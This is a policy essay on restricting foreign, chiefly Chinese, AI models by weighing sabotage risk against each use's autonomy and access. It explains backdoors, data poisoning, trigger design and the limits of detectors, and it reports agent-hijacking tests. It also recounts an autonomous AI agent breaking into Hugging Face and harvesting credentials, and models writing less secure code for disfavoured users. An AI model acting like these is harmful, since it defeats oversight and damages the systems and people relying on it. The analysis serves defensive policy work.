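# Matching origin restrictions on AI models to the autonomy and access of each use

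## How autonomy and access change the risk of sabotage

Several governments restrict AI models based on their country of origin. These origin restrictions may depend on the developer's nationality, its ownership or the laws it is subject to, and the current disputes mostly concern Chinese models. Some restrictions are blanket bans, which cover every use within their scope apart from listed exceptions. Others are tiered rules, which get stricter as the use gets riskier. The choice between them depends largely on how much more dangerous the same model is in a program that can change the settings of a power plant than in one that summarizes old reports.

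Most of the argument is about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement. A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so every prompt leaves their systems. Many Chinese models come in both forms. "Using DeepSeek" can mean typing into an app run by a company in Hangzhou, or running a downloaded file on a machine with no internet connection.

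Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers' models made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on the site (models made by fine-tuning, merging or otherwise building on another model) had a Chinese base. Nobody has a full count of their use, because a downloaded model can run on any suitable machine. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

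### Three worries that origin rules often merge

People who want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work tend to have several things in mind at once, and the remedies differ.

Hosted apps and interfaces typically put user data under the developer's control, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, and the data may be sent to China, where the government or a competitor might gain access to it. Running the weights locally or with a trusted cloud provider removes most of that exposure. An essay in War on the Rocks treats the routing of data through Chinese servers as a separate problem from the poisoning of models. Lawfare describes a company that, after an attack, used a self-hosted open-weight model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events without having to send out any sensitive data. Czech and Lithuanian rules on connections to China also address the difference between hosted and local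 use.

Hidden sabotage is harmful behavior that someone deliberately builds into a model and intends to escape notice in testing. Running the model locally does not remove it, because the behavior is in the weights and comes with the download. Eric Rescorla, an internet-security engineer, writes in a working draft on AI security policy (ekr, 2026) that local models are "somewhat safer" than hosted ones but may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained them. Sabotage can also expose data even when the model runs locally. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) covers data exfiltration by backdoored models that have tools and can send data out themselves. Local running therefore fully protects data only where the machine has no outside connection.

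Models can also have ordinary weaknesses that nobody planted but outsiders can exploit. In agent hijacking, for example, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) reads, causing the agent to act against its user. A buyer can measure such weaknesses in a model from any country.

Policy writing often mixes different worries about a model's origin, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* is a typical example. It grants that a model on American hardware sends no data to China, then within a few paragraphs discusses political slant (a separate complaint, about what a model tells its readers), vulnerability to hidden instructions, and backdoors, which are hidden sabotage that a trigger activates. Sabotage and plain weakness can be somewhat hard to tell apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and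 colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of TrojAI, a program that the research arm of the US intelligence community started in 2019 to study backdoors. The program found that clean models often pick up exploitable shortcuts on their own, and that these can set off detectors. Even so, sabotage is the worry for which the developer's identity matters most directly, and the one that neither running a model locally nor ordinary testing settles.

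### What sabotage needs

A hidden behavior costs nobody anything until four conditions hold together.

Harmful behavior has to be in the model's weights. Malicious code packed in with a model file is an older and better-understood danger, and malware scanners are the first line of defense against it, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Behavior in the weights is subtler because the model has learned to do what the attacker chose when a certain input appears. The developer can train this in, and so can an outsider who gets a small amount of material into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their data. The attack failed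 with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The planted behavior in those runs was crude, with the model producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor. Even so, poisoned web pages could end up in the training data of a Californian laboratory as well as a Chinese one, so a trusted origin lowers the chance of sabotage but does not remove it.

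Next, the trigger, which is the input or circumstance that switches on the hidden behavior, has to occur in use. It can be a phrase, a topic or a fact about the user. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses test triggers keyed to the user's location, network address and language. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often work too, which makes the trigger easier to find and more likely to be set off by accident.

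Sabotaged output does harm only if no person or program stops it from taking effect. For example, a reader can catch a false sentence in a summary by checking the original, and another program can reject a bad command.

Finally, for sabotage to do serious harm, the model needs access to something valuable. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detection system with a backdoor that lets through traffic marked by an attacker, and warn that a hidden trojan in energy production could cause catastrophic power outages. The same model on a laptop with access only to a folder of press releases could do little more than spoil some summaries.

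### Why testing cannot rule sabotage out

A sabotaged model behaves normally on nearly every input, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never see the harmful behavior. Training does not reliably remove it either. In 2024, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper showed that a range of safety-training methods failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted. Newer work focuses mostly on detection and has made real progress under favorable conditions.

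TrojAI pursued two approaches to detecting backdoors. Checking the weights for statistical anomalies is fast but works much less well on large, complex models. Working backward from the model to the trigger did better but needs far more computing. In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated sabotaged from clean models perfectly. Evaluators then ran the same detectors on a set of 12 models that included backdoors that fired less reliably, and in the worst case they did roughly as well as random guessing. Reese and colleagues write that defenders who find a backdoor still cannot be certain they have removed it. They also say the program only partly covered, or did not cover, several areas, including models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents.

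Microsoft built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, and tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K2 has a trillion. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It has more trouble reconstructing open-ended harms such as insecure code, which are among those a buyer of a coding model would most want to exclude. It also relies on sabotaged models leaking fragments of the data that poisoned them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried plain sampling on a model whose backdoor responded to the topic of Harry Potter, and only one output in 512 was related to it. Backdoors from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, may operate through the model's normal machinery, according to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*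 (2026). If so, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss them.

In the most recent result, Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models without running the suspect model. An attacker who knew the method evaded it by training against it, without weakening the backdoor. The larger obstacle for origin rules is that the method compares the suspect model with a trusted copy of the base model. It can therefore help a buyer who distrusts whoever fine-tuned the model, but not one who distrusts the original developer.

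There is also a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors, though so far a narrow one. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that in a restricted class of networks a trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace, even for an examiner with every weight and unlimited computing power. Their proof does not cover language models, and they describe earlier constructions that do apply to some language models as far from practical. Khilar notes that proofs of this type assume the attacker constructs the weights, which a developer does but someone who slips documents into a training set does not.

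A clean test result therefore lowers the probability of sabotage, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Reese and colleagues recommend layers of defense (checks on where a model came from, filters while it runs, and continuous monitoring). Several of these layers can catch or contain a bad output regardless of what is in the model's weights. How well they work depends on how the user has set up the system.

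### Autonomy and access

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and calls on the agent for a search query or a summary. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for preferences and advice while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an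 *observer* with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Another agent may have many tools but ask before using them.

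Access is close to this idea of agency but somewhat wider, because it includes the data, tools, credentials, networks and equipment that a system can reach. It needs its own scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organization's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. That is sensible for autonomy, but a ranking by autonomy alone would place the unsupervised calculator above an agent that holds the passwords to a payment system and asks a clerk to click "approve" forty times a day. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4.

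### Expected loss, with invented figures

The four conditions translate into a product:

expected loss = p × t × u × D

Here p is the probability that the model carries sabotage, t is the probability that the trigger occurs during the period of use if the model does carry sabotage, u is the probability that the resulting output takes effect unchecked, and D is the damage the model could do. Autonomy mainly affects u, access mainly affects D, and the developer's origin affects p. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

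| Use (invented figures) | p | t | u | D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer, a person reads the results | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | $100,000 | $20 |
| Agent with access to valuable systems | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $20 million | $50,000 |
| The same agent, model of trusted origin | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $20 million | $5,000 |
| Summary that alone decides a $20 million matter | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | $20 million | $50,000 |

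The agent's expected loss is 2,500 times the summarizer's, with the same model in both. The damage within reach accounts for a factor of 200, the likelier trigger for 5 and the weaker checking for 2.5. Switching to a developer whose models are one-tenth as likely to carry sabotage cuts the agent's expected loss to $5,000, which is still 250 times the summarizer's with the distrusted model. The user could get the same tenfold cut by keeping the distrusted model and limiting the agent's reach to $2 million. Limiting its reach to $1 million and strengthening checks so that only one bad output in ten gets through would cut the expected loss to $500.

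A summarizer can carry as much risk as an agent. Suppose an official awards a $20 million contract based on a model's summary of the bids. Changing only D in the summarizer's row raises the expected loss from $20 to $4,000. If the official never opens the bids, u rises from 0.2 to 1 and the expected loss to $20,000. If the trigger is also something likely to appear in such a file, such as the name of a favored bidder, t might be 0.25, and the expected loss rises to $50,000, the same as the agent's. A rule that sorted uses by type of software would miss this risk, because the summarizer has no tools or credentials and a human formally makes the decision.

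### Where the formula falls short

Nobody knows p. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because detection methods are limited. When two uses run the same model, p cancels out of the ratio of their expected losses, so the agent's expected loss is 2,500 times the summarizer's whatever the value of p. Even if sabotage were certain, the summarizer's expected loss would be $2,000. The agent's expected loss exceeds that whenever p is above 1 in 2,500. Two ministries with very different estimates of p could therefore agree about the summarizer but disagree sharply about the agent.

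A more serious defect is that the formula assumes the trigger fires at random. An attacker would choose triggers that fire on valuable targets and not on others, if only to avoid discovery, so multiplying averages is misleading. If one of 100 machines has $20 million within reach, the others have nothing, and the trigger fires only on that one, the average t is 0.01 and the average D is $200,000, which multiply to $2,000 per machine. The true average is $200,000, a hundred times as much. Anyone using the formula has to estimate t for the particular use, and should set it high wherever a foreign government would care about the target. The value of a target can also change after approval. Just Security notes that code a model writes for a startup may later end up with a defense contractor.

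The formula also covers one user at a time, whereas a flawed model can fail for many at once, as can derivative models that inherit the flaw. If 10,000 offices each run the summarizer with an expected loss of $20, their combined expected loss is $200,000. But their losses aren't independent. There is a 99% chance that the model is clean and nothing happens, and a 1% chance that it is flawed, in which case the offices together can expect to lose $20 million. No single office would see a reason to act on a $20 expected loss, but a government responsible for all of them might. This is probably the best argument for restricting even low-risk uses by origin. But a ban that pushes every office onto the same approved model would still leave them all exposed to any flaw in it, even if p falls.

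## Summarizing and classifying documents offline

Suppose a ministry wants to sort twenty years of correspondence. It downloads a Chinese open-weight model, copies it onto a computer with no network connection and gives it one letter at a time. The model returns a summary, or a label such as "urgent" or "routine." This is close to the least autonomy and access a useful model can have, so if any use of a distrusted model carries little sabotage risk, this one should.

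### What isolation removes

A language model only produces text. It can send an email or delete a file only when other software treats that text as a command and carries it out, and the ministry's software only passes in a letter and saves the model's output. If the model wrote a command to erase the archive, the command would appear as a strange line in the summary. The model also cannot send the letters to anyone, because the machine is not connected to a network.

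These protections come from the machine and the software around the model, so they hold even if the model carries hidden sabotage. They can still fail through carelessness, for example if nobody scans the model file for malware, or if someone later connects the machine to a network or gives the model a search tool. The summaries also leave the machine at some point, and a sabotaged model could write part of a confidential letter into a web address inside one. An email program that loads images automatically would then send those words to whoever owns the address. Saving and opening the summaries as plain text largely prevents this.

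Even offline, a model can leave out the paragraph that names a supplier's owner, describe a territorial dispute in one side's terms, or label an urgent complaint as routine. Some Chinese models slant their answers on certain subjects without any secret trigger, and researchers can measure this slant much more easily than sabotage.

### Political slant in models run locally

The main official figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates are fairly low.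 In one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 aligned with misleading party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). CAISI ran the weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service, so a filter on the company's servers cannot explain the difference.

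CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of party talking points that a model's answer aligns with, averaged across the questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, and 7% in English, with minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not directly comparable with the September ones because the questions changed.

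Just Security reports that CAISI has found that the slant increases with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin. The Kimi K2 results do not support this. Later assessments give no newer figures on slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost, and its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards.

The gap between languages matters for an office that reads Chinese documents. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers on subjects sensitive to the party, 32 from each of four models. They found propaganda framing in 94% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of answers from DeepSeek. They also found factual errors in 34% of DeepSeek's answers.

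Two copies of the same model can also differ. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 and a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers deviated clearly from the others, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about US politics, neither copy stood out. An office therefore needs to test the exact copy and settings it will use. Further training may do little to correct such deviations. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's "information guidance," so a derivative model with a European name may still carry it.

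The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judged DeepSeek more harshly, but on less evidence. Its *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports that Chinese official talking points made up about 80% of DeepSeek's reply to a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine, although the question did not mention China. When the service asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticized China, DeepSeek described good relations and left out the criticism, while Western systems gave examples. Just Security attributes these findings to DeepSeek-R1, but the service does not name a version or say how many questions it asked. Its warning that every question helps to train Chinese AI applies to the hosted app, not to an offline copy.

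Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking a model what it knows, but a summarizer is given the facts, and that seems to make a difference. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, after discarding any that one of three comparison models flagged as unsafe. Of R1's replies, 97.3% were canned statements favorable to China and the rest were refusals, and the behavior persisted when R1 ran locally. Yet they found no censorship when R1 summarized or translated 55 Wikipedia pages and 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet. This is probably the most reassuring result for offline summarizing. But they define censorship as a refusal or a canned reply, so their test might have missed a summary that left out a paragraph.

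### Errors that wait for a trigger

An office can find a model's slant by asking it enough questions, but this seldom reveals an error that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Running the model offline does not keep triggers out, because they can arrive in the documents. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), for example, examines models that describe what a piece of code does, with triggers placed in that code. Some triggers are fixed snippets, and in the most flexible version another model writes the trigger to suit the surrounding code.

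*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoored classifiers built from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral. The researchers poisoned the models so that a trigger in the text made them return a label of the attacker's choice. They used four known attack methods, with triggers ranging from a rare word to an ordinary-looking sentence. Two of the five tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, and the others were to identify question types, toxic comments and news topics. The main results are averages over three runs, each with 200 clean examples and 300 triggered ones. Accuracy on clean text was between 84% and 96.8%. With the trigger present, both the Chinese and the French model returned the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time.

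An ordinary audit would probably miss such an attack. Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy sorts 10,000 files, five of which contain a trigger (the figures are invented). It makes about 1,000 mistakes unrelated to the trigger. An auditor who checks 500 files at random has a 23% chance of drawing at least one of the five, and would see it as just one of about 50 wrong labels. Automatic detectors also raise false alarms. The experiment compared them at a setting meant to flag about 5% of clean inputs, so in this example someone would have to read roughly 500 clean files.

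The attackers in that experiment knew the sorting task in advance, but a Chinese developer does not know what labels a foreign benefits office will invent, so it would have to plant a more general behavior. Khilar describes a small model that agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong, after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", while its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%. Someone who knew the phrase could perhaps write it on an application next to "this claim is complete," though Khilar's example uses simple factual questions and not forms.

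A topic can also serve as a trigger, in which case nobody has to insert anything into the documents. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker is the model's builder, which is also the fear behind origin rules. In one method tested, the attacker collects questions about a topic, such as a politician, and adds an instruction to describe that person negatively. A capable model writes the answers, and the attacker then deletes the instruction and trains the target model on the original questions with the slanted answers. Over more than 1,000 evaluations, the sabotaged models largely kept their general ability. Topic triggers were better than fixed phrases at producing negative slant, and both had trouble producing positive slant.

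The defenses that Das and colleagues tried reduced the slant, but they either made the model substantially less useful or needed a lot of computing. One of them compares the suspect model's output with the output of a second model that the user trusts. An office with a good enough trusted model might prefer to use that model for the summaries instead.

### When a label decides

An official can quickly check a statement in a summary against the source. Finding omissions is harder because it requires reading the whole document, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A realistic routine is to read the important documents in full, regardless of their summaries, and a random sample of the rest.

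When a label routes a file automatically, no person reads it first, and some errors are much less likely to be noticed than others. A saboteur would usually want those errors. An applicant will complain if a model wrongly marks a benefit claim as suspect and the payment stops, but nobody complains when the model marks a false claim as valid and the office pays it. A security alert wrongly labeled "urgent" wakes an engineer, who finds nothing, while one wrongly labeled "harmless" closes without anyone looking. An intelligence report that the model ranks as low priority may never reach an analyst.

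An office can reduce unnoticed errors without changing the model. It can let the model reorder a queue but not remove files from it, although this helps little if staff never reach the bottom. It can have people check a random sample of the files the model marked as needing no attention, which catches common errors better than rare, targeted ones. Or it can run a second model from an unrelated developer and have a person review the files on which the two models disagree.

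Foreign-policy work needs such checks whatever country the model comes from. *Hawkish AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that off-the-shelf language models are inconsistent and often lean toward escalation in crisis scenarios.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The self-hosted log analysis that Lawfare describes is close to offline use and involved very sensitive data. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the company behind the model library, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyze the attack log with leading models through commercial interfaces. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish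 a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* refers to a single undisclosed American one.

The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. Neither the attacker data nor the credentials in the log left the company's environment.

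The case is weaker evidence for offline use than it first appears, because Hugging Face describes running "analysis agents," which suggests more autonomy than a summarizer has, and does not mention disconnecting the machines. The company may have relied on its control of the servers to keep the data from leaving them.

Hugging Face was also lucky in who the intruder turned out to be. Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its own models were behind the intrusion. Z.ai had no obvious reason to hide OpenAI's tracks, but Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was when it chose the model. If the intruder had worked for the Chinese state, a sabotaged model could have labeled the most revealing events as noise. Intruders also write much of an attack log, so such an intruder could have put a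 trigger for the sabotage there.

Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and, as a precaution, began replacing other secrets more broadly, so a password missing from the model's list might still have been changed. The company also relies on language models at an earlier stage, to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. That system raised the alarm in this case. If it had labeled the signals as noise, the intruder might have stayed inside longer.

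Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. GLM-5.2 was only a month old at the time, and NIST published CAISI's assessment of it on July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### When offline use carries little risk

Using a model offline to process the ministry's old letters carries little sabotage risk as long as the machine stays disconnected and the output remains text that no program acts on. The low risk also depends on people looking at the source before they make a decision, unless a mistake would be easy to notice and reverse.

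The developer, its government and anyone else who might know a trigger should also have no stake in how the office handles the documents. This condition is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the documents are about. Summarizing Danish planning applications with a Chinese model will usually meet it. Using the same model on the same machine to summarize bids for a port contract that a Chinese company wants, or to sort asylum claims from Uyghurs, does not.

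A sabotaged model cannot leak documents from a machine that really is isolated, however secret they are. The danger lies in the decisions people base on its output. A rule that barred foreign models from all sensitive data would therefore exclude some fairly safe offline uses, and it would not cover the port contract if every bid were public. For files in which the developer's government has a stake, the office can keep the same isolated machine and load a model from another country. Summarizing and sorting seldom need the most capable model, so the switch would probably have little effect on the quality of the work.

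## Coding agents and agents with access to infrastructure

A coding agent is useful because programs act on its output. That also makes it riskier than an offline summarizer, which is fairly safe because no program acts on its summaries. The agent reads existing code, writes changes and runs commands to check them, and some companies also let it deploy the result. Its access usually grows with each of these steps, and so does what a saboteur could gain.

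### From reading code to deploying it

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its payroll website. The agent starts by reading the repository, which holds the site's code and the history of changes to it. In an April letter to Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) pointed out that such a tool may read much more than the file a developer has open. It may read the code for logins and encryption, as well as fixes for security holes. A saboteur could use this information to break in, but only if it leaked. At this stage, the risk depends mostly on where the model runs and whether the agent has an internet connection.

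When the agent writes the fix, a saboteur no longer needs a connection, because the model can leave out a check on who may open a payslip or add a software library with a known security flaw. The flaw stays in the website even after the company switches to another model. The flawed code also runs with the website's access to salaries and bank details, which the agent may never have had. In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with the security company Chainguard to steer generated code toward vetted components. The committees took this as a sign that agents choose components faster than people can review them.

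The agent tests the fix by running commands, often on a developer's computer and with the developer's permissions. Those permissions may include access to saved passwords, cloud keys and other machines on the company network, all unrelated to payroll. A single bad command could copy a key or install a program that keeps running after the task ends.

At deployment, the last step, an agent that can publish the new version can expose every user to a flaw within minutes. If the company sells software, its updates also carry the flaw to customers who never chose the model, some of whom may be defense contractors.

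A company can stop the agent at any of these steps. It might let the agent write code in a throwaway copy of the repository but have a developer run the tests and publish the result. "Coding agent" therefore covers uses with very different risks, and a single rule will be too strict for some or too lax for others.

### Agents that run cloud systems or equipment

An agent with administrator credentials for a company's cloud account can directly copy databases, delete servers and control who else has access. Someone often has to accept a coding agent's changes before they take effect, but this agent's changes, including bad ones, take effect immediately. If its account can grant permissions, it can also give itself more access.

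Damage to industrial equipment can be harder to undo than damage to software, since a burnt-out transformer can't be restored from a backup. But equipment is easier to protect in one respect. A pump has a safe range of speeds, and a simple controller with no AI in it can refuse any command outside that range. A range check can't protect a database from being copied, because the same copy command can be routine maintenance or theft.

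An agent with network access may also be able to go beyond the tools it was given. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's newest model on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the testers told the model to attack, so the test did not measure hidden intentions. But the result means that a sabotaged agent inside a small, weakly defended network could do damage well beyond its assigned job.

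### CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek-R1

Much of the worry about Chinese coding models goes back to an experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that are sensitive in China. The model's answers on such subjects show a political slant.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The researchers began each prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a phrase about the customer that did not change the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan." They tried 121 such variants and sent every prompt five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. They ran R1's published weights rather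 than using DeepSeek's service.

Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the grading model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. That is accurate enough to find a general pattern, but 85 answers are too few to show whether the grading model was equally accurate for every phrase.

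R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase in the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, meaning relative to the 19% baseline. The relative increase is about 43%, and the rise in percentage points is 8.2.

The headline figure of 27.2% is based on small counts. Each variant produced 250 answers, so the figure represents 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than the normal rate would give. The largest difference among 121 variants is also likely due partly to chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, since CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when prompts mention Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet.

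In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt that mentioned Uyghurs and combined several of the sensitive phrases. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Every run of the prompt produced an application with severe flaws, and 35% of the applications stored passwords insecurely. The flaws were much milder when the request was for a football fan club's website. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the task in detail.

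CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values." Training to meet them may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association may have affected its coding. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but it fits the results better than sabotage does. A saboteur would gain little from a flaw that appears unpredictably in an extra 8 programs out of 100, and frequent refusals would draw attention to the model. Under either explanation, the code R1 writes for a Tibetan organization is less secure.

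The experiment also shows that a model's origin can be ambiguous. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model's biases were often more extreme than those of the full model, yet a rule based only on who built the base model would have classed it as American.

The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, later looked for a similar effect in newer models. It ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Booz Allen, 2026). The tasks included writing, checking and changing code, and the prompts presented the user as, for example, a developer supporting a Chinese or an American government agency. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* reports that three of the four Chinese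 models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and one of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model did not show this effect.

This is more worrying than the Tibet result, because a foreign state would have an obvious reason to want flaws in American government code. But 130% is again a relative figure. A model that normally left one flaw in every ten programs would now leave 2.3. A single American model is also a weak basis for comparing countries, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this kind of government work. It would be worth having an independent team repeat the test with more American and European models before anyone bases a rule on this result.

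### Tests of agent hijacking

CAISI has tested agent hijacking in simulated workplaces. It says its earlier experiments used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools and a legitimate task in one of four environments: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The evaluators hide a malicious instruction in the task material and check whether the agent carries it out.

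CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and American models included hijacking tests. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reports that agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. The rates varied by task. R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a phishing email rate of 48% for V3.1 and zero for the leading American model.

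A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private test in which agents worked with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, CAISI used a practice set to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tried that attack in new scenarios with four malicious goals. The attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also had an automated system develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

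That second comparison slightly favors the American models, because CAISI ran them with their developers' extra filters and ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any, as a buyer hosting them would by default. The test with newly developed attacks also covered only one malicious goal and one way of delivering it. Even so, the DeepSeek results would have badly misled a buyer who used them to judge GLM-5.2. In July 2026, *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, also found large differences among Chinese models on an index of resistance to common attacks. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover hijacking.

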